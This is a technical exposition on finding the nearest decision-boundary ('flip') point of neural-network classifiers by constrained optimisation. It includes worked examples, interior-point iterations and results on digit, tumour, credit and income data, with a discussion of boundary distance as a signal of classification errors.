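# Computing the closest decision-boundary point of a neural network by constrained optimisation and homotopy methods

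## The nearest input that changes a classifier's answer

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network used as a classifier computes a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. Inputs with the same prediction form regions, and the decision boundary between these regions is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. The distance from a given input to the nearest point on this boundary is the size of the smallest change that would produce such a tie. In a rejected loan application, that change shows what would have had to differ in the applicant's record, while for a photograph its size measures how much the image can be disturbed before the prediction could change.

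In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) called points on the decision boundary "flip points" and posed finding the closest one as a constrained optimisation problem. They wanted to explain individual predictions and judge how far to trust them. They also hoped to move badly placed boundaries by adding flip points to the training data. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, solve nearly the same problem with minimum-norm attacks.

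### Scores and ties

An input is a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. From these the network computes one raw score per class, the logit; fᵢ(x) stands for the logit of class i. Most classifiers then apply the softmax function, which turns the K logits into positive scores that sum to one:

zᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. It keeps the classes in the same order, and two classes have equal scores exactly when their logits are equal.

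Let c be the class that the network predicts for x, and r a rival class. Their logit difference is

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_r(x),

which is positive where c is ahead of r and zero where the two tie. With only two classes, the decision boundary is simply the set where g = 0. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary write the same condition as a softmax score of exactly ½.

The gradient ∇g is the list of g's derivatives with respect to each input number, and it points in the direction in which g rises fastest. The gradient does depend on whether we use the logit difference g or the softmax score z. With two classes, the gradient of z is ∇g multiplied by z(1 − z), and at g = 10 that factor is about 0.000045. Far from the boundary, the softmax score is therefore almost flat, even where the logit difference has a substantial slope.

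The equation g = 0 removes one degree of freedom, so the boundary is usually a curve when the input has two numbers and a surface when it has three. According to *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026), this holds with probability 1 for a two-class network that has smooth activation functions (the functions inside its neurons) and was trained by gradient descent from random initial weights.

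### The optimisation problem

Distance needs a norm, a rule for measuring the length of a change. The usual choice is the Euclidean norm ‖v‖, the square root of the sum of squares. For two classes, the closest flip point p to the input x solves:

minimise ‖p − x‖ subject to g(p) = 0 and l ≤ p ≤ u

The lower and upper bounds l and u keep each input value within its permitted range. For example, they keep a pixel between black and white. Inputs that must be categories or whole numbers need further constraints.

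With more than two classes, a tie between c and r is on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher. The constraints then become f_c(p) = f_r(p) and f_k(p) ≤ f_c(p) for every other class k. One solves this problem for each of the K − 1 rivals and keeps the nearest solution.

A small example shows why the inequalities are needed. The input is a single number a, and the three classes have logits 0, a − 2 and 2a − 2. At a = 0 the first class has the largest logit. The first and second classes tie at a = 2, but this is not a flip point because the third class has a higher logit there, 2. The closest flip point is a = 1, where the first and third classes tie.

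We can drop the inequalities if we want only the nearest flip point over all rivals. Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar (2026) prove this in *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* for any continuous classifier with a unique prediction at x. Suppose p is the nearest point at which c ties with any rival, but some class k scores higher than c at p. Then f_c − f_k is positive at x and negative at p, so it is zero at some point on the straight line between them. Classes c and k tie at that point, which is nearer to x than p, contradicting the choice of p. The argument still holds when the inputs are bounded, because the line between two permitted points stays within the bounds. For one particular rival, however, the inequalities are still necessary, as the three-class case shows.

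### A linear classifier

When g is linear, the answer comes from a formula. Let the input have two numbers, a and b, and let

g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5.

At x = (2, 1) the logit difference is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, and its length is 5. A step of length t can therefore lower g by at most 5t, and it achieves this only by going straight against the gradient. A step of length 1 is just enough:

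p = x − (g(x) / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g = (2, 1) − (5/25)(3, 4) = (1.4, 0.2)

Substitution confirms it: 4.2 + 0.8 − 5 = 0. The closest flip point is (1.4, 0.2), at distance 1.

The nearest point depends on the norm. If length means the largest change in either number, the best move lowers both by 5/7, or about 0.71. If it means the sum of the changes, the best move leaves a unchanged and lowers b by 1.25. Rescaling one of the inputs also changes the nearest point, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ask for a norm "appropriate to the data", with features normalised and weighted by their importance.

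Bounds on a and b can also change the closest flip point. If b must be at least 0.5, the point (1.4, 0.2) is not permitted, and the closest permitted flip point is (1, 0.5), at a distance of about 1.12. If a must also be at least 1.5, then g is always at least 1.5, so no permitted flip point exists.

### Why the target lies on the boundary

Researchers who study how to explain automated decisions call an input with a different label a counterfactual. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as explanations in 2018. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh (2019) object in *Debugging Trained Machine Learning Models Using Flip Points* that the closest counterfactual is ill-defined for a continuous model.

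In the linear example, the point (1.4 − 3t, 0.2 − 4t) has g = −25t for any positive t, so it has the other label, and its distance from (2, 1) is 1 + 5t. This distance is 1.05 when t = 0.01 and 1.005 when t = 0.001, and halving t always gives a closer counterfactual. The distances approach 1, but the point at distance 1 is a tie and doesn't have a different label, so the search has no solution.

Some papers keep the language of counterfactuals but modify the definition. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) assigns the boundary to the other class and describes this choice as debatable. *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (2023) accepts approximate counterfactuals where no exact one exists. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) suggest asking for the shortest change such that going any further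 in the same direction alters the label. In the example, this gives (1.4, 0.2), which lies on the boundary. The objection of O'Leary and Yousefzadeh is therefore correct but matters little for the counterfactual approach, since the limiting distance is the same in every version. The flip-point formulation adds an equation, g(p) = 0, that a solver can impose and check.

A closest flip point exists whenever there is any flip point. If q is a flip point, nothing farther from x than q can be the closest, so it is enough to search the ball around x with q on its surface. Because the logits are continuous, the flip points within that ball form a closed set, one that contains all its limit points, and the distance to x attains its minimum on a closed and bounded set. This argument depends on whether the inequalities are strict. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary first required the two tied classes to score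 strictly higher than all others, which excludes three-way ties, even though a sequence of flip points can have a three-way tie as its limit. Their later paper, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), requires only that no other score be greater, so these limits also count as flip points.

Several flip points may share the smallest distance. The distance itself is always unique.

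### What holds at a solution

For a curved boundary there is usually no formula, but the solution must satisfy certain equations, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. To derive them, it helps to minimise ½‖p − x‖², which has the same solution as ‖p − x‖ and simpler derivatives. Leaving the bounds aside, one forms the Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with an unknown multiplier λ:

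L(p, λ) = ½‖p − x‖² + λ g(p)

Setting its derivatives with respect to p and λ to zero gives

p − x + λ ∇g(p) = 0 and g(p) = 0.

These are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. The first one means that the displacement from x to p is parallel to the gradient of g at p. Since that gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, the displacement meets the boundary at a right angle. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves this geometrically. A ball around x that just reaches p has no boundary points in its interior, so it touches the boundary at p without crossing it. If the displacement met the boundary at a slant, moving p along the boundary could bring it closer to x. In the linear example, the displacement (−0.6, −0.8) is −0.2 times the gradient (3, 4), so λ = 0.2.

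Each active constraint beyond g = 0 has its own multiplier. With b held at 0.5 or above, the displacement to the closest permitted flip point is (−1, −0.5), which is not parallel to (3, 4), and the bound's multiplier accounts for the difference. In the multi-class problem, each class outside the tied pair adds a nonnegative multiplier, which can be nonzero only if that class joins the tie. Alexandr and colleagues count n + K − 1 equations for the full system, compared with n + 1 without the inequalities.

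The derivation requires ∇g(p) to be nonzero. It fails for g(a) = (a − 1)², which is zero at a = 1 and positive on both sides. From x = 3, the only flip point is a = 1, where the gradient is zero, so the first equation becomes −2 = 0. In such a case, the two classes tie but the prediction never changes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary consider this extremely unlikely in a trained network.

The condition uses the gradient at p, which is unknown until the problem is solved and may point in a different direction from the gradient at x. Suppose g(a, b) = b − a², whose boundary is a parabola, and x = (0, 1.5). The gradient at x is (0, 1), and moving against it reaches the boundary at (0, 0), a distance of 1.5. But the closest flip points are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), at a distance of about 1.12. At (1, 1) the gradient is (−2, 1), and the displacement from x is (1, −0.5), which is −0.5 times that gradient.

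*The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (Yueksel, 2026), which studies how to advise people after an automated rejection, distinguishes three distances that are easy to confuse. The first is the linearised distance, |g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖, at which g would reach zero if it were linear. The second is the distance from x to the first boundary crossing along the gradient direction. The third is the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, and it can never exceed the second. For the parabola, the three distances are 1.5, 1.5 and 1.12.

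Yueksel also shows that rescaling the score can change the linearised distance without changing any decision. For the linear classifier, the linearised distance at (2, 1) equals the true distance of 1 when computed from the logit difference, but is about 14.8 when computed from the softmax score minus ½.

### Curvature

The point (0, 0) on the parabola also satisfies both KKT equations, since the displacement (0, −1.5) is parallel to the gradient (0, 1), but moving along the curve in either direction gets closer to x. A second-order condition on curvature rules out such points. At the closest flip point, the boundary must not curve towards x more tightly than a circle whose radius is the distance from x to that point. A tighter curve would enter the ball of that radius around x, so some of its points would be nearer.

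At (0, 0) the parabola curves towards x with a radius of curvature of 0.5, which is less than the distance to x of 1.5, so the point fails the test. At (1, 1) the radius of curvature is about 5.6, which is greater than the distance of 1.12, so the point passes. If a boundary curves away from x, the point passes however tight the curve is.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, give the condition in this form and count curvature as positive where the boundary bends towards the input. Every boundary point they measured on image classifiers had positive curvature in some directions and negative in others. A flat approximation therefore has some error at all of these points, and its size depends on how strong the curvature is.

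### A local minimum with two neurons

Even a point that passes both tests may be only a local minimum, better than all flip points in its neighbourhood but not the closest overall. Two neurons are enough to produce one. The rectified linear unit, relu(x), is a common activation function that equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Let the input be a single number and let

g(x) = 3 − relu(x) − 2·relu(−x).

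The graph of g is a tent with a peak of 3 at x = 0. It falls by 1 per unit of x to the right and twice as steeply to the left. The decision boundary therefore consists of only two points, x = 3 and x = −1.5, where g is zero.

At the starting point x = 0.5, g = 2.5 and the gradient is −1, so moving right lowers g and leads to the flip point at x = 3, a distance of 2.5. The closest flip point is x = −1.5, at a distance of 2.0, but on the way there g rises from 2.5 to its peak of 3 before it falls. A method that lowers g at every small step therefore cannot reach it. The same problem occurs from every starting point between 0 and 0.75, which is halfway between the two flip points.

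Checking the KKT conditions does not reveal the mistake, because both flip points satisfy them, with λ = 2.5 at x = 3 and λ = 1 at x = −1.5. Each is also a local minimum, because no other flip point is near it. Only comparing the two distances shows which point is closer, and that requires knowing both points.

Boundary points are easy to list when the input is a single number, but with hundreds of pixels the boundary may have many folds and separate pieces. A standard solver stops at one local minimum and gives no indication of whether a closer point exists elsewhere. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary acknowledge that they cannot guarantee their computed flip points are the closest. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models and Application of Homotopy Methods* (2019), Yousefzadeh adds that a trained network's output can be constant over vast regions and very steep in others, so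 the gradient at x may be almost useless as a guide.

A computed flip point that satisfies g(p) = 0 and the other constraints still gives an upper bound on the minimum distance from x, whatever method produced it. In the two-neuron network, the flip point x = 3 means that the prediction can change within a distance of 2.5. Proving that it cannot change within 1.9 requires ruling out flip points in the whole interval from −1.4 to 2.4, and such a proof is computationally hard for large networks.

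## Solving the problem directly for handwritten digits and tumour data

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary solved the closest-flip-point problem with general-purpose optimisation software on several standard data sets. Two of these, MNIST and the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, have only continuous inputs, so the search needs no special rules for categories. MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The Wisconsin data describe 569 breast masses, each either malignant or benign, by 30 features measured in images of cell samples.

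Yousefzadeh and O'Leary converted each 784-pixel digit image into Haar wavelet coefficients, which record differences in brightness between neighbouring blocks of pixels at several scales. They kept 100 coefficients that carried little overlapping information and used them as the network's input. All their digit distances are Euclidean distances between these lists of coefficients.

Both networks have 12 hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The digit network narrows from 500 neurons per layer to 100 and has about 1.2 million weights and biases. The tumour network narrows from 40 neurons to 5 and has about 2,800. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result u through the activation function erf(u/σ). The error function,

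erf(t) = (2/√π) ∫₀ᵗ exp(−s²) ds,

rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Training sets one width σ for each layer. A small σ makes the curve almost a step, while a large σ makes it almost a straight line around zero. Unlike relu, the curve has no kink, so its derivatives exist everywhere.

### Derivatives through the layers

A solver needs to know how g changes with each input number. In his thesis, Yousefzadeh derives this layer by layer. Let y₀ = x be the input and, for each hidden layer i, let

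uᵢ = Wᵢ yᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and yᵢ = erf(uᵢ/σᵢ),

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the layer's weights and bᵢ its biases. The derivative of erf(t) is (2/√π) exp(−t²), so a small change in a neuron's sum u changes its output by the factor

d = (2 / (σ√π)) exp(−u²/σ²).

Put these factors on the diagonal of a matrix Dᵢ, and let Jᵢ be the Jacobian of layer i, the matrix of derivatives of yᵢ with respect to x. The chain rule then gives

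Jᵢ = Dᵢ Wᵢ Jᵢ₋₁, starting from J₀ = I, the identity matrix.

The output layer applies no error function, so the Jacobian of the logits is W₁₃J₁₂. The gradient ∇g is the Jacobian's row for class c minus its row for class r.

A chain of two neurons, each with weight 2, no bias and σ = 1, illustrates the recursion. At x = 0.5, the first neuron's sum is 1 and its factor is 0.415, so the derivative of its output is 2 × 0.415 = 0.83. Its output is 0.843, which gives the second neuron a sum of 1.69 and a factor of 0.066. The derivative after two layers is 2 × 0.066 × 0.83, or about 0.11. At x = 1.5, the derivative is already down to about 0.0003 after the first neuron. Twelve layers can shrink a gradient to almost zero, and changing σ is one way to counteract this.

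The alternative to these formulas is finite differences, which change one input slightly, evaluate the network again, and divide the change in output by the change in input. This takes 101 evaluations for a digit and 31 for a tumour. The chain rule needs only one forward pass, which computes the sums, and one backward pass, which multiplies the difference of the two output rows by one layer's matrices at a time. It is also more accurate. In a finite difference, a large step adds error from the function's curvature, and a small step loses precision by subtracting two nearly equal numbers. The best step size keeps about 8 of the usual 16 digits. Yousefzadeh calls analytic derivatives "generally more efficient and reliable".

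### Softmax saturation

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary imposed the tie on the softmax scores. The derivative of score zᵢ with respect to logit fⱼ is

∂zᵢ/∂fⱼ = zᵢ(δᵢⱼ − zⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. With two classes, z₂ = 1 − z₁, and the chain rule gives

∇z₁ = z₁(1 − z₁)∇f₁ − z₁z₂∇f₂ = z₁(1 − z₁)∇g.

The factor z₁(1 − z₁) is ¼ at the boundary. It is close to zero far from the boundary, which is called saturation.

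Saturation misleads a solver about how far away the boundary is. Most solvers replace a curved constraint by its tangent at the current point and move to where the tangent meets the target value. For the constraint z = ½, the tangent indicates that g must fall by

(z − ½) / (z(1 − z)) = sinh(g),

although the true figure is g. The two nearly agree at g = 1, where sinh(g) is 1.18. At a softmax score of 99%, g is 4.6 and sinh(g) is 49.5, so the proposed step is about 11 times too long. At g = 10 it is 1,100 times too long. Above about g = 37, a computer working to 16 digits rounds z to exactly 1, and a finite difference of z is then usually zero in every direction.

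The constraint g = 0 avoids this and has the same solutions, although the multiplier at a solution differs by a factor of four. With more than two classes, the difference of the logarithms of two softmax scores is again the logit difference. Paiton and colleagues (2026) define the boundary by a zero logit difference. Even with the constraint g = 0, the factors in the matrices Dᵢ remain in ∇g and can still make it small.

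### One iteration of an interior-point method

Yousefzadeh used the software packages IPOPT, NLopt and MATLAB's Optimization Toolbox. He recommends interior-point methods, which IPOPT implements, for such problems. The linear classifier g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 is simple enough that one iteration can be followed by hand. As before, the input is x = (2, 1), b must be at least 0.5, and the closest permitted flip point is (1, 0.5).

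The method first turns the inequality into an equation with a slack variable s, which measures the room left before the bound:

b − 0.5 − s = 0, with s > 0.

It then adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective, −μ ln s, where μ is a small positive number. The barrier grows without limit as s approaches zero, so it keeps the search away from the bound. The problem becomes:

minimise ½‖p − x‖² − μ ln s subject to g(p) = 0 and b − 0.5 − s = 0

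With multipliers λ for the tie and ν for the bound, the KKT conditions are

p − x + λ∇g(p) − ν(0, 1) = 0, g(p) = 0, b − 0.5 − s = 0 and sν = μ.

The last equation comes from the barrier's derivative, −μ/s. It is a smooth replacement for the original problem's condition that either the slack or its multiplier is zero.

The iteration starts at p = x, with s = 0.5, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 and ν = μ/s = 0.2. The tie condition fails because g = 5. Newton's method replaces each equation by its tangent and solves the resulting linear system for the changes in all the unknowns at once. The full step would change a by −0.818 and both b and s by −0.636, and would raise λ to 0.273 and ν to 0.455. It would reach g = 0, but it would also make s negative and lower b to 0.364, below its bound.

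The method therefore shortens the step. A common rule lets a slack lose at most 99% of its value, which here allows 0.778 of the full step. The new point is (1.364, 0.505), where g has fallen from 5 to 1.11. Solvers shorten the step further if it improves neither the barrier objective nor the fit to the constraints.

Repeating the Newton step with μ = 0.1 leads to the point (0.878, 0.592), which lies on the decision boundary but away from the bound. Reducing μ to 0.01 moves the solution to (0.985, 0.512), and reducing it to 0.001 moves the solution to (0.998, 0.501). In practice, a solver lowers μ after only a few steps, before each barrier problem has converged.

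For a tie between two digits, each of the other eight classes adds a slack, f_c(p) − f_k(p). In a real network, g is also curved, so its second derivatives enter the linear system. Many solvers estimate these derivatives from successive gradients. The system grows with the number of inputs and constraints, which is one reason to use GPU solvers for larger image networks.

The starting point x is a natural choice, since it has distance zero and breaks only the tie condition. If λ starts at zero and no inequality interferes, the first Newton step is

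−(g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖²) ∇g(x),

the formula for a linear classifier. The search therefore begins in the direction of the gradient at x and corrects itself as it meets new gradients. On a 2017 MacBook, each closest flip point for the digits and tumours took less than a second.

### The digits

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks to classify handwritten digits, each on a different half of the 60,000 training images. Each network classified its own half perfectly and the other half with about 97.6% accuracy, which left roughly 700 mistakes per network to study. For every image, they computed the closest flip point between the predicted class and each of the nine others.

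The softmax scores of the mistakes ranged from 31% to 100%, and those of the correct predictions from 37% to 100%. More than 73% of the mistakes had scores of 80% or more, yet nearly all the mistakes lay close to the boundary. One image shows an 8 that the first network read as a 3 with a score of 98%. From nearest to farthest, its distances to the closest flip points were:

| Rival digit | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
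|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.51 | 2.16 |

The boundary with the true class, 8, is by far the nearest. A score of 98% for the 3 leaves at most 2% for the 8, so their logits differ by at least 3.9. This difference drops to zero over a distance of 0.16, so although the network is confident at this image, g falls steeply, by at least 24 per unit of distance on average.

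For every misclassified image close to a flip point, the nearest of its nine flip points was the one for the correct digit, or was tied with it. A user would see a warning that the 3 above might be an 8. It's less clear how much of this information requires optimisation. The class with the second-highest logit is an obvious guess at the correct answer and takes no extra computation to find, so it would be the natural baseline.

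Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used distance to the boundary to select training images. They ranked the 30,000 images in the first half by this distance and selected the 9,463 that lay within 0.75. A new network trained only on these reached 97.9% accuracy on the test images, compared with 97.98% for the network trained on all 30,000. Training on random subsets of the same size gave 96.2% on average over 50 trials, and training on the images farthest from the boundary gave 90.6%. The distant images probably did worse because they resemble one another and do not determine where the boundary lies. The saving applies only to retraining, because ranking the images requires a trained network.

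For each training image the network misclassified, they also added one flip point to the full training set, labelled with the image's correct class. Test accuracy rose from 98.2% to 98.6%, or about 40 more correct images out of 10,000. This gain is modest, and retraining the same network from different random weights can also change its accuracy slightly.

### The tumours

For the tumour data, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. The network correctly classified all the training cases and 94.7% of the test cases. The mean distance to the closest flip point was 0.022 for misclassified test cases, 0.103 for correctly classified test cases and 0.106 for training cases. The last two distances are similar, so training had not simply moved the boundary away from the training cases.

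Every wrong prediction had a softmax score of at least 97.4%, and the average score was above 99% for both right and wrong predictions. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that distance to the decision boundary reliably identifies possible errors and that the softmax score does not.

The distances support the first half of this conclusion, but the sample is tiny. The test set has about 114 cases, so 94.7% accuracy means about six mistakes, and a mean over six cases doesn't show how far the two groups overlap. The distances also depend on the feature scaling. The researchers divided each standard-error feature by the corresponding mean and scaled the other features to lie between 0 and 1.

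The averages also don't show that softmax failed. Scores of 97.4% and 99.9999% look similar but correspond to logit differences of 3.6 and 13.8. If the mistakes scored near 98% and most correct cases scored above 99.99%, a threshold between the two would separate most correct cases from the mistakes, even though the averages could differ by only about two percentage points. Comparing two measures of confidence requires knowing how well each ranks correct predictions above mistakes.

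### Distance as a measure of confidence

The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction receives a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen mistake. The AUROC is 1 if the confidence score ranks every correct prediction above every mistake, and 0.5 if it ranks them no better than chance.

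Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, made this comparison on larger image networks. They measured distance by the largest change in any pixel and estimated it with a quick search along one gradient direction. The data sets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Each row compares the two scores on the same trained networks:

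| Data and network | AUROC of distance | AUROC of softmax score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 | 0.959 | 0.937 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 0.948 | 0.941 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28 | 0.893 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.847 | 0.868 |

Distance to the boundary identifies mistakes better than the softmax score with 10 classes, about equally well with 100, and worse with 1,000. The setup favours distance, because Yan and Weng trained these networks to pull misclassified images towards the boundary and push correctly classified ones away. The softmax score is therefore a much stronger alternative than the 2019 experiments suggest. *Deep learning interpretation* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020), the published version of that work, claims more cautiously that flip points "can help identify mistakes", which fits these results better.

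Distance to the decision boundary can help identify errors even when confidence is high. In *MiniFool*, Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025) examined 200 particle jets (sprays of particles from collisions) that a network had assigned to one class with at least 87% confidence. Half of these classifications were wrong, and overturning them took smaller changes to the input than overturning the correct ones. Misclassified MNIST digits also changed label more easily than correctly classified ones, and about 80% of them changed to the correct label. The method balances the size of the change against the fall in the score, so it doesn't compute the closest flip point, but the pattern matches the 2019 results.

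Kalita and Singh (2026) give evidence against a general advantage in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. They applied six mild changes to each image, such as a slight blur or a two-degree rotation, and scored how stable the prediction was. Across 16 combinations of network and data set, this score detected mistakes on clean images with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence.

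Their explanation is also relevant to distance. They prove that the label can change only if the gap between the two highest logits is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits. The network's output already contains this gap, so stability adds information only if the logits of wrong predictions move more than those of right predictions with the same gap. Kalita and Singh found almost no such difference on clean images (AUROC 0.515).

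The linearised distance, g / ‖∇g‖, can improve on g only where the steepness of g differs between right and wrong predictions, as it may have done for the 8 read as a 3. Kalita and Singh's mild changes are not chosen to follow the steepest direction, so their result does not rule out the advantage that Yan and Weng found on CIFAR-10. Stability was also more useful when something had distorted the confidence itself, separating clean images from deliberately altered ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for softmax.

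In some networks, distance and the logit gap rank images in much the same order. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) found rank correlations of up to 0.86 between the two in networks trained to resist adversarial examples. They warn that distance may mean little in fragile networks, where every image lies near the boundary, and *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026) repeats the point for medical images. But this warning concerns resistance to attack. Yan and Weng measured tiny median distances in an ordinary network, but the median for correct predictions (0.00089) was about five times the median for mistakes (0.00017).

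None of these uses of distance requires the global minimum. Yousefzadeh reports that for small two-class networks his solvers almost always reached the same point, which makes him confident that it was usually the closest. Agreement is weak evidence when the searches share a starting point. For example, in the two-neuron network, every downhill search from 0.5 stops at the same wrong point. The digit and tumour networks were also small and smooth, which makes agreement more likely.

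Such errors matter less for ranking predictions. Yan and Weng's crudest estimate, which follows a single straight line, reached an AUROC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 at 825 images per second. A more careful search for the smallest change reached 0.963 at 18 images per second. The errors matter more for a claim that no change smaller than the computed distance can alter a prediction, because one overlooked flip point within that distance refutes it.

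A short distance to the boundary is also a poor sign of a mistake on its own, because correct predictions far outnumber mistakes. The first digit network correctly classified all 9,463 training images within 0.75 of the boundary, which make up 32% of its half. If the same share of correctly classified images in the other half were that close, a threshold of 0.75 would flag about 9,200 of them. Even if it also caught all 714 mistakes, only about one flagged image in 14 would be misclassified. A lower threshold would flag fewer correct images but could miss some mistakes. O'Leary and Yousefzadeh found the same difficulty in credit data, where mistakes lay fairly close to the boundary but correct predictions could be close or far.

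A threshold chosen for one network may not suit another. When Yan and Weng trained a network to resist adversarial examples, the median distance from its mistakes to the decision boundary roughly tripled, but distance was no better for identifying mistakes than before (AUROC 0.825, against 0.829). Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest basing the threshold on the data, so that a prediction is doubtful if its distance to the boundary is smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

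Flek and colleagues applied a similar test to seven events that the IceCube observatory at the South Pole had identified as probable tau neutrinos. They assumed an uncertainty of about 10% in each recorded signal. One event lost its tau-neutrino classification under changes within that uncertainty, while the other six kept theirs until the assumed uncertainty was about ten times larger. Simulated events that the network had wrongly classified as tau neutrinos also typically lost that classification under changes within the 10% uncertainty. The original analysis had expected about 0.5 false identifications among the seven events.

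## Categories and whole numbers in credit and income records

Credit and income records contain categories, such as marital status, and whole numbers, such as a count of accounts. The solvers used for digits and tumours let a feature take any value between its bounds, so on these records they may stop at 24.1 accounts or a marital status of 60% married. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020) computed flip points for three such data sets in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*. The credit-scoring company FICO released 10,459 records of homeowners, each labelled as a "Good" or "Bad" credit risk. The credit-default data cover 30,000 credit-card clients. The Adult data contain 48,842 census records, labelled by whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year.

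### One-hot and integer constraints

One-hot encoding gives each category its own input, which is 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. If the only work classes were private, state and self-employed, a private employee would be (1, 0, 0). For a variable with m categories, the search for a flip point needs the constraints

d₁ + … + d_m = 1, with each dⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, used a small network to predict law students' grades from an entrance exam, an earlier grade average and race, coded as 0 or 1. They searched for the smallest change that would bring the predicted grade to the average. When race could take any value, the search returned race values of −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53 for four students. Bounds of 0 and 1 would rule out the first two values but not the last two.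 Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result. This method requires a run for every combination of categories, and the eight categorical variables in the Adult data have tens of millions of combinations.

The relaxed problem drops the whole-number constraints but keeps the bounds. It allows more points, so its smallest distance is never greater than the original problem's.

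Rounding the relaxed solution can move it off the decision boundary, so the other variables must then be solved for again. For the linear classifier g(a, b) = 3a + 4b − 5 and the input (2, 1), the closest flip point is (1.4, 0.2), at distance 1. Suppose b must be a whole number. Rounding b to 0 and leaving a at 1.4 gives g = −0.8, but g must be 0 on the boundary. Solving again for a with b = 0 gives (1.67, 0), at a distance of 1.05.

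### Branch-and-bound and penalty terms

Other whole values of b might give a closer point, and branch-and-bound checks them systematically. The relaxed solution has b = 0.2, so the method splits the problem into one branch with b ≤ 0 and another with b ≥ 1, and solves the relaxed problem in each. The first branch gives (1.67, 0) at distance 1.05, and the second gives (0.33, 1) at distance 1.67. Both solutions have a whole b, so the search stops and returns the first, which is closer.

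In larger problems, the method splits any branch whose solution still has fractional values. For a category, one new branch sets dⱼ = 1 and the other sets dⱼ = 0. The method discards a branch if its relaxed distance exceeds the distance to the best whole-number solution found so far.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary suggest combining branch-and-bound with an interior-point method. For a neural network, however, discarding branches is unsafe because it relies on knowing the shortest distance within each branch, and a local solver may return a longer one. In the two-neuron network, for example, the solver returns a distance of 2.5 although a flip point lies at 2.0. If another branch had a solution at 2.2, the method would discard the branch containing the closer flip point. A comparison on 1,000 income records showed that standard solvers do miss closer flip points on mixed data. *ACE* (2025), a method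 for finding counterfactuals, also runs a local solver in each branch, so the same caution applies.

The alternative is to add a penalty to the objective that pushes values towards whole numbers, for instance

ρ Σ dⱼ(1 − dⱼ).

Each penalty term is zero when dⱼ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum, ρ/4, when dⱼ is one half. An ordinary solver can then handle the problem without branching. But the penalty initially rises at rate ρ as dⱼ moves away from 0 or 1, so with a large ρ, a search that starts at the actual record never leaves that record's categories. One therefore starts with a small ρ and raises it gradually, and the answer can depend on how quickly ρ increases.

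### Records without an exact tie

Solving g = 0 can also miss the nearest point with the other label when inputs must be whole numbers. In the linear example, if a and b must both be whole, the nearest tie is (3, −1), at a distance of 2.24. But the point (1, 0) is only 1.41 away and has the other label, because g = −2 there. If g were 2a + 4b − 5, there would be no tie, because 2a + 4b is always even and cannot equal 5.

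Switching a category can likewise jump across the decision boundary without landing on it. The closest flip point may then be farther away than the closest record with a different prediction. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) therefore requires the score to be at most zero instead of exactly zero.

Russell's formulation has a closest solution whenever it has any permitted solution, because its inequality includes ties. The objection that the closest counterfactual is ill-defined, which Yousefzadeh extends to this formulation, therefore does not apply. For mixed records, the inequality is a better constraint than requiring an exact tie. Adjusting the continuous features can often produce an exact tie, but that tie need not be the smallest change that alters the prediction.

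### Flip points restricted to chosen features

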